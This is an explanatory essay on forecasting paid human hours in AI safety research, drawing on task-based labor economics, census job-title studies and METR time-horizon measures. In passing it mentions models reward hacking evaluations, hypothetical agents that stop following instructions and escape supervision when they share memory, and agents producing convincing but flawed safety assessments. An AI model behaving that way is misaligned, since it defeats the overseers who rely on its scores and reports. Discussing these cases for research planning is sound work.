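# Conceptual Novelty and Labor Demand in Forecasts of the AI Safety Research Workforce

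## The reinstatement effect and the work of AI safety research

AI safety research is technical work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because a system pursues aims its makers did not intend or because somebody misuses it. A workforce forecast for this field estimates how many hours of paid work people will do in it at a later date. This is difficult to estimate because a more capable model takes over research tasks that people used to do, but also behaves in new ways that somebody has to investigate. Labor economists call the loss of human tasks to machines the displacement effect, and the gain from new tasks that people do better than machines the reinstatement effect.

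Forecasters of the reinstatement effect have to decide how to treat conceptual novelty, the degree to which a research problem had not been stated before under any name. A renamed problem is one that researchers already studied under another name and now study in newer systems. New problems might create new jobs while renamed problems create none, since the field already has people working on them. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the answer changes the forecast.

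Forecasters who agree about the future can also publish different totals because they define the field differently. In November 2026, Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* described the term "AI safety" as nearly monopolized by a circle of nonprofits that mainly fear existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its control over its own future. *AI safety technical research*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, points out that much relevant work, especially in universities, is not labeled as safety research.

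### Tasks and research lines

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, such as labeling a transcript or designing an experiment. A research line is a set of tasks directed at one safety problem. In the interpretability line, for example, researchers try to explain in human terms why a model does what it does. In the control line, they look for ways to stop a powerful system from doing harm even if the system is unsafe. Each line contains many tasks, most of which fall into five categories: framing a problem, building tests for it, running experiments, examining what the model did, and judging how strong the evidence is.

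The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, does all five when it measures how long a piece of software work a model can complete. To frame the problem, METR had to decide that human working time was a sensible unit for a model's ability. To build the tests, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff assemble self-contained tasks with success criteria that a program can check, and they pay skilled professionals to attempt most of them while being timed. Running the experiment starts with connecting a new model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. The staff adjust the scaffold on a small set of tasks, then launch six runs of every task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all. In theory the runs take a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need fixing, and the staff start again.

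Software and people then search the runs for reward hacks, in which the model earned its score without doing the work as intended. Several human reviewers check the suspicious runs. Finally, the reviewers finalize the scores, and METR decides whether it can vouch for the estimate. The process takes at least one to two weeks for each model.

The mix of tasks varies by role. According to 80,000 Hours, empirical researchers do a lot of programming, while many theoretical researchers spend much of their time proving theorems or developing mathematical frameworks. A research lead proposes projects and sets direction, while a contributor carries out the research and, in empirical work, has to be a very good engineer. Researchers also spend time on tasks other than research. Scott Emmons, who described his working day for *what is it like doing ai safety work*, listed administration, advising undergraduates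 and reviewing other people's papers alongside brainstorming and coding.

Evidence is harder to judge in some kinds of research than in others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith sorts research by how people tell a good result from a bad one. In some domains, they need only ask whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is correct. Conceptual research allows neither kind of check, so people have to rely on thinking the matter through, and he considers humanity's record at this much weaker. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make a system's aims match what people want. Carlsmith counts a lot of it as normal science and some of it as conceptual research.

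AI systems automate a line of research unevenly, one task at a time. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, completed research work without help. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. A Russian news report on the same findings, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds 29% for building the environments in which a company trains and evaluates its models, a task close to building a safety test. The percentages cover all of OpenAI's research, not just its safety work, and they depend on which jobs the staff chose to hand over. Even so, they vary enough between tasks that it is hard to call a whole line of research automated or not automated.

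### Displacement, reinstatement and labor demand

Automation means that machines or software do tasks that people did before. In *Automation and New Tasks*, the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a collection of tasks, each of which a firm gives to either labor or capital. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019), a summary of their paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), uses a shirt company as an example. The company must decide which of its tasks (designing, knitting, accounting and selling) to leave to people and which to give to software or robots.

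Labor's share of tasks falls when machines take over tasks that people did (the displacement effect) and rises again when new tasks appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines (the reinstatement effect). The internet had both effects. It probably lowered demand for corporate librarians by making information much easier to search for, as NBER notes, and it created jobs for search engine optimizers, who try to get a company's pages ranked high in search results.

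A new task creates jobs only if people can do it better or more cheaply than machines. If software had been able to optimize web pages from the start, the internet would have created that task without creating jobs for people to do it. The displacement and reinstatement effects also don't necessarily balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo found them about equal in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but over the following thirty years displacement sped up and reinstatement weakened. These results cover a whole economy over decades, and a small research field could easily behave differently.

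Labor demand here means the human hours that employers and funders will pay for, not the hours a problem may need. A safety problem might require ten thousand hours of careful reading but support no jobs if nobody funds it. Forecasters often convert hours into full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee, or 1,800 hours a year at 40 hours a week for 45 weeks. A researcher such as Emmons spends some of those hours on administration and advising undergraduates, so one FTE yields somewhat less than 1,800 hours of research.

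### Capability jumps and time horizons

A capability jump is a marked rise in what AI models can do from one generation to the next. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) expresses one such jump in hours of human work. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which gives a model further training. People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

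The ratio comes from a single task in which success was measured by time, so it may not carry over to framing a problem or judging an argument. It also doesn't determine the effect on employment, because a laboratory that needs 4.4 hours instead of eight can pay for fewer hours or run more experiments.

The more familiar measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a human expert takes, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the leading models had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. That horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024.

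A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a system can work unattended or a quantity of labor. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, although an employer would pay a person for a thousand hours. The people who set the human times come to each task with little context, as a new hire would, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do an experienced professional's working day. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

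There is also a dispute about how well any of this describes work inside a company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the critic Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their own use of AI to calculate the length of task their systems complete with 80% success. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, while estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Other evidence from the same month supports this criticism. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. METR asked models to design new evaluations, which is clearly safety research, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according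 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Two hypothetical cases

Suppose a laboratory pays people to check whether its models cheat on tests, a problem researchers have studied for years. A suspicious run by the current model produces a short transcript that a reviewer can assess in ten minutes. The laboratory reviews 200 such runs for each of six model versions a year, which takes 200 hours, or about a ninth of an FTE. The next model works for days at a time, and a reviewer needs three hours to assess one suspicious run. Reviewing the same number of runs now takes 3,600 hours a year, or two FTE. Demand for reviewers has risen without any new idea, though someone may have given the problem a new name.

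Now suppose that another laboratory finds that two AI agents that follow instructions when working alone stop doing so once they share a memory. Assume that nobody has stated this problem before, under any name. Four people spend three months, or 1,800 hours in total, working out how to detect it. By the fourth month, AI agents build the tests, run them and write up the results, and one person spends two hours a week checking the output. From then on, the problem requires a twentieth of an FTE.

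A forecaster who counts new ideas will record one for the second laboratory and none for the first. Over two years, however, the first laboratory adds 6,800 human hours and the second just under 2,000. These numbers are invented, and others would reverse the order. If agents soon learn to review the long transcripts reliably, the first laboratory's additional hours will shrink to very few. If the second laboratory does not trust agents to report on other agents, its four people may stay for years. A forecaster needs to know how often each case occurs, how many hours of human work it adds, and when people stop doing that work.

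### Who uses workforce forecasts

Funders use such forecasts to decide which lines of research to pay for and whether to spend on people at all. Carlsmith counts computing power and staff among the investments that automated alignment research will require, and a grant-maker with a fixed budget must divide it between them. The expected duration of the work matters as much as its volume. A funder who foresees something like the shared-memory case would do better to fund a six-month contract than a five-year post.

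Training programs decide how many people to admit and what to teach them well before those people look for jobs, so the demand that matters is the demand when their students finish. 80,000 Hours warns that some entrants may need several years to acquire the skills, although exceptional people from other quantitative fields have made the switch in less than a year. It also attributes the difficulty of getting jobs in the field to a shortage of managers. If that is still true, training more junior researchers may increase the number of applicants without much increasing the number of people employed in the field.

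A laboratory can meet a rise in safety work by hiring, by moving its own staff, or by buying more work from AI agents. OpenAI's documented workweeks on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September 2026, partly because it hired new people and partly because existing researchers moved to this work. Its job advertisements would not have shown those moves. Its spending on agents also rose, and by October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices.

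People choosing careers need forecasts that look furthest ahead, and they need them for particular tasks more than for the field as a whole. Someone deciding whether to become a contributor or a research lead is in effect betting on which work humans will keep doing longer, programming or choosing problems. OpenAI's own researchers are unsure about this. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* describes a survey in which staff still rated themselves above the models at picking promising directions, but one of them, a specialist in early model training, doubted that the advantage would last long.

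## Choosing what to estimate: new ideas or human hours

A forecaster of safety research jobs could count the new problems that each generation of models raises, or estimate the hours that people will work on all problems, new and old. New problems are easier to count because they are named and described in papers, while few employers publish how their staff spend their hours. But the number of new problems can rise while human hours fall, and the economic model behind the term "reinstatement effect" helps to explain why.

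### Labor's share of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo picture the work of an industry as a line of tasks that runs from N−1 to N. They order the tasks so that people's advantage over machines grows toward the upper end. A point I on the line marks the limit of automation: machines do every task up to I, and people do the tasks between I and N. Automation moves I up the line and takes tasks from people. New tasks move N up and give people more to do. Since the line always has a length of one, each new task at the top also pushes an old, automated task off the bottom. (Nothing important changes if the line starts at zero and simply grows.)

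The share of an industry's income that goes to workers depends on this division of tasks and on prices:

labor share = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × (r / w)^(1 − σ)]

Here Γ is labor's share of tasks, adjusted for productivity, w is the wage divided by labor's productivity, and r is the cost of capital divided by capital's productivity. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace one task with another. When σ equals 1, the exponent is zero, so prices drop out and the labor share is Γ, which in this case equals N − I.

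Suppose that N is 1 and I is 0.60, so labor's share is 0.40. New tasks raise N by 0.10, and the share rises to 0.50. Machines then learn to do another 0.08 of the tasks, which raises I to 0.68 and lowers the share to 0.42. Labor's share ends only 0.02 higher than it began, even though machines now do a fifth of the tasks that people originally did (0.08 out of 0.40), and the people who did them may not be able to do the new ones. With other values of σ the amounts differ, but automation still lowers labor's share and new tasks still raise it.

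The model has a clean break at I, but real research rarely does. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, assume that people still spend some time reviewing and correcting what a machine produces. If machines do a fraction *a* of the tasks, and each still takes a person a fraction *v* of the original time, then human time per unit of output is 1 − (1 − *v*)*a*. When machines do 60% of the tasks and review takes a fifth of the original time, people still work 52% of their former hours, rather than 40%. A firm in this model automates a task only if computing and review together cost no more than human work. People therefore keep any task whose result takes as long to check as to produce.

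### Why novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient

"New task" has a narrow meaning in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. New tasks enter at the top of the line of tasks, where people have the advantage, so they create work for people by definition. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge in their first footnote that some new tasks, such as automated detection, suit machines better, and they set these aside. A clearer name for the rest is "new human tasks", meaning tasks that nobody did before and that people, not machines, do when they first appear.

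A new idea is therefore not sufficient for reinstatement. If, from the start, AI agents can build and run the tests for a new safety problem and interpret the results more cheaply than people can, the problem creates almost no jobs.

New work for people doesn't require a new idea either. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, describe the tasks that offset automation as new versions of existing tasks in which labor has the advantage. For example, computers gave administrative assistants and analysts of loan applications more specialized functions, even though lending itself was not new. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a model of how rapid AI adoption might affect the whole economy, includes AI oversight and human verification among the new tasks, though people checked one another's work long before AI existed.

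New ideas might still predict new human work, even though either can occur without the other. Smoking, for example, predicts lung cancer very well, although it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease. The model can't be used to test this because it doesn't include conceptual novelty. A forecaster would have to compare the hours people spent on new problems with the hours they spent on old problems that had been renamed.

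Counting new job titles does not avoid this difficulty. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) lists seventeen occupational categories in which it predicts AI agents will create net demand for people, including AI Compliance Officer, AI Ethics Reviewer and Algorithmic Accountability Manager. But it estimates the number of new jobs by multiplying displaced positions by a ratio, so the number of categories does not affect the total. In the lowest scenario, 58,000 displaced positions lead to between 29,000 and 46,000 new ones, on the assumption that new tasks replace 50–80% of the jobs lost. The paper presents the 50–80% range as a plausible bound informed by Acemoglu and Restrepo's work, and acknowledges that they did not report it directly.

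### How Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred reinstatement

Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred their 2019 estimates of reinstatement from what American industries had paid for labor since the Second World War, not from a count of ideas or tasks. They divided changes in the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers, into parts. One part came from productivity, another from shifts of activity between sectors that use different amounts of labor, and a third from price changes that led firms within an industry to favor labor-intensive tasks over capital-intensive ones, or the reverse.

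These price changes could explain only some of the movement in each industry's labor share. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the rest to changes in which tasks people and machines did. They interpreted a fall in this remainder as displacement and a rise as reinstatement.

A remainder can easily include other factors, such as firms' markups over cost, which also affect how much of an industry's income goes to workers. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) treats markups as a separate factor. Still, the 2019 paper compares its estimates with several other measures of automation and new tasks across sectors, and the comparison supports its interpretation.

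This is how Acemoglu and Restrepo arrived at the weaker reinstatement after 1987. Productivity also grew more slowly over those thirty years, and growth in the wage bill slowed sharply, almost stopping in the last two decades. A lack of new ideas is an unlikely explanation for the weaker reinstatement, since the same period produced the commercial internet and the smartphone. The economy created less new work in which people had the advantage.

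Reinstatement is not guaranteed to recover. In the Acemoglu and Restrepo model of 2016, automation can limit itself because it lowers the cost of producing with labor, which gives firms less reason to automate further and more reason to create tasks for people. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, this correction fails and machines end up doing all the tasks.

When people get new tasks, they seem to work more. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by traits such as education, age and gender, between 1980 and 2016. An additional 10% of new tasks went with 26% more hours worked per person and an 8.5% rise in a group's relative wage. A 10% loss of tasks to automation went with 8.2% fewer hours and a 12% fall in the relative wage. These comparisons leave out some indirect effects, such as displaced workers competing for other groups'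 jobs. They also cover only tasks that people got, regardless of how old the underlying ideas were, so they support counting new human tasks rather than new ideas.

### From a share of tasks to paid hours

A larger share of tasks does not guarantee more work for people, and a smaller share does not guarantee less. Acemoglu and Restrepo connect the two with an identity:

wage bill = value added × labor share

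Value added is the value of an industry's output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys from others. A business with $10 million of value added and a labor share of 0.40 pays its workers $4 million. Suppose automating some tasks lowers the labor share to 0.32. If lower costs attract so many customers that value added grows to $13 million, the wage bill rises to $4.16 million. Economists call this gain the productivity effect, and here it raises labor demand without any new tasks. If value added grows only to $11 million, the wage bill falls to $3.52 million. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn of losses like this when the displaced workers were low-paid and the machine is only slightly better.

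Most safety research has no customers in this sense. The closest thing it has to value added is its budget, which may not grow when research gets cheaper. With a fixed budget of $10 million, the same automation would cut spending on people to $3.2 million. But a laboratory that can afford ten times as many evaluations might want twenty times as many and raise the budget. The size of the productivity effect in this field therefore depends on how funders react to falling costs. Any forecast includes an assumption about this, and it is better to state that assumption.

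The forecaster still has to convert money into hours. At $100 an hour, $4 million pays for 40,000 hours, or about 22 FTE. If competition for researchers raises the cost to $120 an hour, the same money pays for about 33,300 hours, or between 18 and 19 FTE. Acemoglu and Restrepo leave this split between wages and employment out of their 2019 model, noting that it depends partly on how readily people supply more labor. The same paid hours can also come from different combinations of workers and hours per worker, as Esposito and Zhang point out, so 20 FTE could be 20 people working full time or 40 working half time.

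### Enlarged work

Someone who prefers counting new ideas could object that renamed problems often bring no reinstatement. In the earlier example of a laboratory that checks whether its models cheat, review time rose from 200 to 3,600 hours a year because the transcripts got longer. If the reviewers were still doing the same kind of task, neither N nor I changed, and the additional 3,400 hours are enlarged work, meaning more hours of tasks that people already did.

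This is correct as a point about the model, but a headcount forecast has to cover everyone whom employers pay, and the laboratory pays for those 3,400 hours however economists classify them. Leaving out such work could also exclude many workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations where job titles or tasks changed, so roughly half took place in other occupations. According to *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), a research summary from MIT's Stone Center, 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970, which means more than four in five had older kinds of jobs.

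Enlarged work needs its own line in the forecast because it responds to different causes than new human tasks do. One such cause is better tools. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of an improved drill, which makes workers more productive only at drilling. If the laboratory reviews a fixed number of runs, software that doubles a reviewer's reading speed will cut the work from 3,600 hours to 1,800. In their model, new tasks for workers always raise labor's share, whereas better tools can lower pay if buyers want about the same amount of the work when its price falls.

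A historical study covered by the systematic review *Technology and jobs* (2022) found that demand for the final product had been a key driver of labor's reinstatement in the steel, textile and automobile industries. If those industries hired more people to do the same tasks, much of that growth would count here as enlarged work. Two forecasters could agree about the hours and still publish different figures for reinstatement, so each should show which hours they counted as reinstatement and which as enlarged work.

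Enlarged work can also disappear quickly, because it concentrates many hours in one kind of task. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T introduced mechanical telephone switching in one American city after another. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that employment of local operators fell by 50 to 80% within a decade of a city's changeover. A forecast that mixed transcript review with a dozen new human tasks would hide the risk of a similar drop in transcript review.

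### What novelty does predict

A training program has a better reason to track novelty, because it needs to know which skills will be scarce. Autor and colleagues found that new kinds of work go disproportionately to younger and more educated people, even within the same detailed occupation and industry. New work also pays more than comparable older work. This premium persists after people enter the work and is largest for the newest kinds. Autor and colleagues think the premium rewards scarce expertise and shrinks as more people acquire that expertise.

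If safety research follows this pattern, a program that taught only the tasks that take up the most hours today would leave its students without the skills that employers find hardest to hire for. The premium also matters when converting money to hours, because a fixed budget pays for fewer hours of a scarce skill.

However, this is evidence about new expertise, not new ideas. Autor and colleagues date new work by when the US Census Bureau first lists a job title, and the bureau added "Artificial Intelligence Specialist" only in 2000, decades after research on artificial intelligence began. A renamed safety problem may require expertise that hardly anyone has, such as following hundreds of agents through a week of activity, while a problem that nobody had stated before may need only ordinary statistics. Curriculum planners would learn more by asking what people will have to learn than by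 asking whether the problem is original.

Novelty also affects what a field may discover. Suppose AI agents that share a memory do stop following instructions, and this turns out to be a common way for AI systems to escape supervision. The four people who spent three months on it would then have contributed more to safety than many years of transcript review. A forecast of hours does not measure that contribution, so a funder who used one to rank problems by importance would put too much money into the problems that take the most hours.

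### Hours needed and hours funded

Labor demand also depends on whether anyone will pay for the work. Autor and colleagues argue that expertise has market value only if it is scarce and helps produce something that has market value, so extraordinary skill at an obscure hobby may earn nothing. Safety research often has no ordinary buyer, so laboratories, donors and governments pay for it instead, for different reasons. A laboratory may fund the tests it needs before it can release a model. A donor can support work that no company would profit from, but only until the money runs out. Government funding may depend on a new law or on public alarm after an incident.

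Statements that the field lacks researchers are evidence of need, but not of future jobs. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes progress on correcting alignment failures as "still bottlenecked by human researcher time". People have to propose a method, run the experiment, and check that the fix works in unfamiliar conditions without making the model less capable. Anthropic could have hired more people to do this, but the response it describes was to build automated researchers that search the literature, propose methods and test them.

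Funding for human work can also fall while the problem remains unsolved. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues examine the proposal to have AI agents do a growing fraction of alignment research as they become more capable, which amounts to a steady rise in I. They point out that alignment research involves many hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Agents could therefore produce convincing safety assessments with undetected errors. A laboratory that believed such an assessment would see little reason to pay people to examine the question further, so its labor demand would fall even if the assessment was wrong.

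The opposite gap occurs when people work without pay. Esposito and Zhang separate hired hours from founder effort, the unpaid time people spend starting a project. A student who spends a summer on an unpaid safety project does research but adds nothing to labor demand. If the project later becomes an organization and hires staff, it adds to labor demand then.

This delay can mislead anyone who relies on current payrolls, because established employers may cut hours before new ones begin to hire. In a simulation by Esposito and Zhang, a sudden gain in AI efficiency immediately cut hired hours by 4.6%, but the same gain spread over seven years caused a dip of only a quarter of a percent. They argue that statistics that record new work late can overstate displacement for years. Their evidence for the AI era is weak so far. In US data through early 2026, they find no link between an industry's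 exposure to language models and its job flows, which is consistent with their model but also with AI having no effect on payrolls.

New organizations are a poor proxy for new human tasks. Existing firms can create new tasks, as Esposito and Zhang note, and new firms can hire people for familiar occupations. A new safety nonprofit that employs ten software engineers adds ten jobs to the forecast but may not create a new kind of work.

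### Matching the quantity to the decision

The people who use workforce forecasts need different quantities, and conceptual novelty matters directly to only a few of them.

| Decision | Quantity to estimate | Role of conceptual novelty |
|---|---|---|
| How much to give to a research line | Human hours the line needs beyond those already funded, and the cost per hour | None, unless it changes the hours or the cost |
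| Whether to spend on staff or on AI agents | Cost of human work compared with computing plus human review, for each task | None |
| How long a research contract should last | Time until people do half as many hours on the task as they did when it appeared | Indirect, if new problems keep people busy for longer or shorter than old ones |
| How many students to admit | Funded FTE when the students finish, with new human tasks and enlarged work on separate lines | None |
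| What to teach them | Expertise that funded tasks will require and that few people have | Partial, since a new problem may or may not need new expertise |
| How many people a laboratory should hire | Hours it will pay for, minus the hours its current staff can supply | None |
| Which kind of research job to train for | Fraction of each task's hours that people will still do over the coming years | None |
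| Which unexplored problems to investigate | Originality and importance of the problems, whatever hours they take | Direct |

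## Sorting research lines into renamed, new and enlarged work

A forecaster who lists new human tasks separately from enlarged work needs a rule for telling them apart. The best-developed rule comes from labor economists, who use it to find new kinds of jobs in the US census. Because it sorts job titles rather than research problems, only some of it applies to safety research.

### How the census gains new job titles

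People who answer the census, or the Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey, describe their jobs in their own words. Clerical coders then look for the best match in the Alphabetical Index of Occupations. According to the Census Bureau's *Changes to the Alphabetical Index of Occupations* (2022), the index lists over 32,000 job titles and assigns each to one of 570 occupation codes.

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) explain in *New Frontiers* how the list grows. When coders keep seeing an answer that fits no existing title, they flag it to managers, who decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The managers added "Mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "Sommelier" in 2010. Both jobs existed in earlier decades, but so few people did them that a general title such as counselor or restaurant server was enough.

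The bureau does not mark which titles are new, and it often rewords old ones. Autor and colleagues therefore compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018. They used software to remove titles that differed from older ones only in punctuation, word order, gender or abbreviation. For each remaining candidate, the software found the three most similar titles in the previous edition. The researchers then judged most of the candidates by hand, searching the whole earlier index for comparable work. They classified 28,315 titles as new.

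The online appendix to *New Frontiers* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists nine rules for judging whether a job title is new. A title counts as new if it narrows an existing one ("Clinical Psychologist" in 1950), adds a specialized tool ("Bookkeeping Clerk, Machine" in 1970) or adds a qualification ("Licensed Addiction Counselor" in 2018). Synonyms, abbreviations, broader versions of older titles and combinations of two existing titles don't count. The researchers rejected "Software applications developer" because the index already had "Software developer", and "Private eye" because it had "Private detective". They discarded about 16% of the 30,332 candidates they reviewed by hand.

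### New expertise in old activities

Most of the titles that passed describe activities that people had attempted before. Autor and colleagues observe that new work often consists of new expertise in an existing activity, such as the skills an electrician needs to install solar panels. It can also come from the growth of a niche, such as nail care. Airplane design is one exception. Orville and Wilbur Wright each told the 1900 census that they were bicycle merchants, and ten years later each gave his occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane". The title "Airplane designer" did not enter the index until 1950.

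Automobile mechanics are a more typical case. They have gained 258 new titles since 1940, from "Carburetor man" to "Hybrid car mechanic". Their job is still to keep cars running, but they have had to learn one new technology after another. If safety research develops the same way, an old problem could keep creating new tasks for people for decades.

The counting rules partly determine the result. Autor and colleagues count a narrower version of an old title as new, which helps explain why narrower versions make up most of their list. A list of only unprecedented activities would be much shorter. The titles show that old activities can produce a great deal of new specialized work, but not that an old activity produces more of it than a new one does.

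New specialties can also appear because the work gets more money. Autor and colleagues found that new titles emerged more slowly in occupations that lost business to Chinese imports, even after allowing for differences in technology. They emerged faster where population changes raised demand. Autor and colleagues (2026) later studied American counties where the government paid for large factories during the Second World War. By 1950, the share of workers in new kinds of jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher in these counties than in comparable ones, with no such difference in 1940. A safety team whose budget doubles may likewise split into specialists without having found a new problem.

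### Counting workers instead of titles

The number of new titles doesn't reveal how many people hold them. The economist Lin, who compared lists of titles such as the 1990 and 2000 census indexes, dealt with this by imputation, which means estimating a missing number from one that is available:

workers in new titles = (new titles / all titles) × workers in the occupation

Suppose an occupation has 40,000 workers and 200 job titles, 10 of them new. The method assigns 5% of the workers, or 2,000 people, to the new titles. This assumes that new titles have as many workers on average as old ones, and that they do so as soon as they appear.

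In 2024, Autor and colleagues used imputation to estimate that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. For their 2026 paper, they obtained confidential survey answers in which about 18 million workers wrote about their jobs between 2011 and 2023. They used software to match each answer to the closest title within the same occupation. They found 18.3% of workers in titles introduced since 1970, while imputation for the same period gave 32.8%.

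The error from imputation varied by occupation. It was largest in sales, where 45% of titles were new but only 7% of workers held them. Imputation also gave more than three times the direct count in farming and mining and in transportation. For technicians, the imputed share of 38.6% almost matched the direct count of 39.4%. Imputation gave too low a share in health services, where 43% of titles were new and 54% of workers held them.

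Some of the gap may come from the direct count, which Autor and colleagues designed to be conservative. If an answer only loosely resembled a new title, they recorded the person as doing existing work. In 2024 they had counted additions such as "Aircraft worker, not specified" as new titles, since a leftover category like this suggests that an occupation is branching out. In 2026 they reclassified such titles as old, because nobody writes "not specified" on a survey form, and without those words the title would match almost any aircraft worker. The same title can reasonably be new in a count of titles and old in a count of people.

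Imputation was better at estimating how new work divides among occupations than at estimating the share of new work within each occupation. Its correlation with the direct count was 0.91 for the first measure and 0.51 for the second. The first correlation is probably higher partly because both methods give large occupations more of the total.

A forecaster of safety research could easily make the same mistake. If 10 of the field's 200 research lines are new, the forecaster might assign 5% of the staff to them. Some of those lines may resemble sales, with many new names and few people working under them, while others may resemble health services. Forecasters can tell them apart only with a record of who works on what.

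### Pay and the age of a title

Autor and colleagues (2026) also used the survey answers to estimate the pay premium for new work. They compared people in new titles with similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county whose jobs already existed in 1970. People in titles from 2000–2018 earned nearly 5% more, those in titles from 1980–2000 earned about 1.6% more, and those in titles from the 1970s earned slightly less.

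Autor and colleagues warn that their data can't separate two explanations for the smaller premiums on older job titles. The premium may fade as a job gets older, or the newest titles may be better-paid kinds of work and the older ones may never have earned much of a premium. To test this, they divided the titles into those linked to new technology and those linked to other changes, such as consumer tastes, and found smaller premiums for older titles in both groups. They think fading is more likely, since it is hard to see why the newest titles would happen to be better-paid work in both groups.

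Even if the premium fades, the data don't show how much of the decline comes from more people learning the skills and how much from employers needing them less. The difference matters for a training program, because there may be more jobs than ever at ordinary pay if the skills have spread, but there may soon be none if employers need them less.

### Ideas that never employed anyone

The index has a selection problem that matters more for safety research than any matching error. A title enters only once enough people hold it, so the index omits ideas that never employed anyone. The Census Bureau describes its minor revisions as a way to handle unlisted titles that people have reported "numerous times".

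Suppose inventors had 100 new ideas in a decade, and five led to occupations large enough for coders to notice. A researcher who compared editions of the index would find those five and could study the workers in detail. But the researcher couldn't learn that the other 95 ideas had created no jobs, and so couldn't estimate the chance that a new idea creates work for people. A forecaster needs that estimate to predict how a new safety problem will affect employment.

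The index also misses ideas systematically. Autor and colleagues think it quite plausible that automation creates new tasks for machines, but they have no way to measure them. If AI agents do all the work on a safety problem from the start, nobody will report a job title for it. Human work that ends is also hard to detect because the bureau does not systematically remove titles that may have died out, so the index can't show how long new work lasts.

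Changes in the index can look like changes in the workforce. In 2020 the Census Bureau moved some job titles from "Supervisors of personal care and service workers" to "Personal service managers, all other". The estimate for supervisors fell by more than the pandemic could explain, while the estimate for managers rose. The bureau also added data science titles, which grouped people whom coders had previously assigned to many different occupations. In both cases, people could change categories without any change in their work. The same could happen if a laboratory renamed its testing team and a forecaster relied on team names.

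Forecasters can avoid much of this because safety researchers usually write about a problem before anyone has a job working on it. A forecaster could list every problem stated in a given year and follow each one for several years, funded or not. The sample would then include the 95 failures as well as the five successes. It would still miss problems that laboratories kept to themselves, and it would contain some ideas that were never meant to become research programs.

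### Three questions for a research line

Researchers could adapt the census method to sort safety research. For each research line, a coder would compare the work done in equal periods before and after a capability jump and ask three questions.

Whether a problem has been stated before depends on how broadly the coder describes it. Every problem has a precedent if it is described as "machines may do what we don't want," but a description that mentions this year's model will have none. One solution is for the coder to write one sentence stating the unwanted behavior and the conditions in which it occurs, without naming models or techniques, and then search older work for the same behavior in the same conditions. Counting new terms can't replace this search, because a renamed problem also comes with new terms.

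To decide whether the human steps differ, the coder lists what people do when they frame the problem, build tests, run experiments, examine the results and judge the evidence. A step differs if someone competent at the old version would need substantial training to do the new one equally well. This test follows from Autor and colleagues' emphasis on expertise, but it is stricter than their rules, under which a new tool alone can make a job title new. For example, a reviewer who reads transcripts with better search software is doing the same task. The coder excludes steps that AI agents do from the start.

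The coder has to check whether total paid hours rise across all safety research, because counting only one line's hours could make a transfer look like growth. If four people leave one safety problem to work on another, the new line gains four people but the field gains none. If they come from a product team, the field gains four. The coder also has to check whether the line caused the change in hours, since a large donation could raise hours without any change in the models.

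The three answers give eight possible outcomes.

| Stated before? | Human steps differ? | Total hours rise? | Outcome | Entry in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
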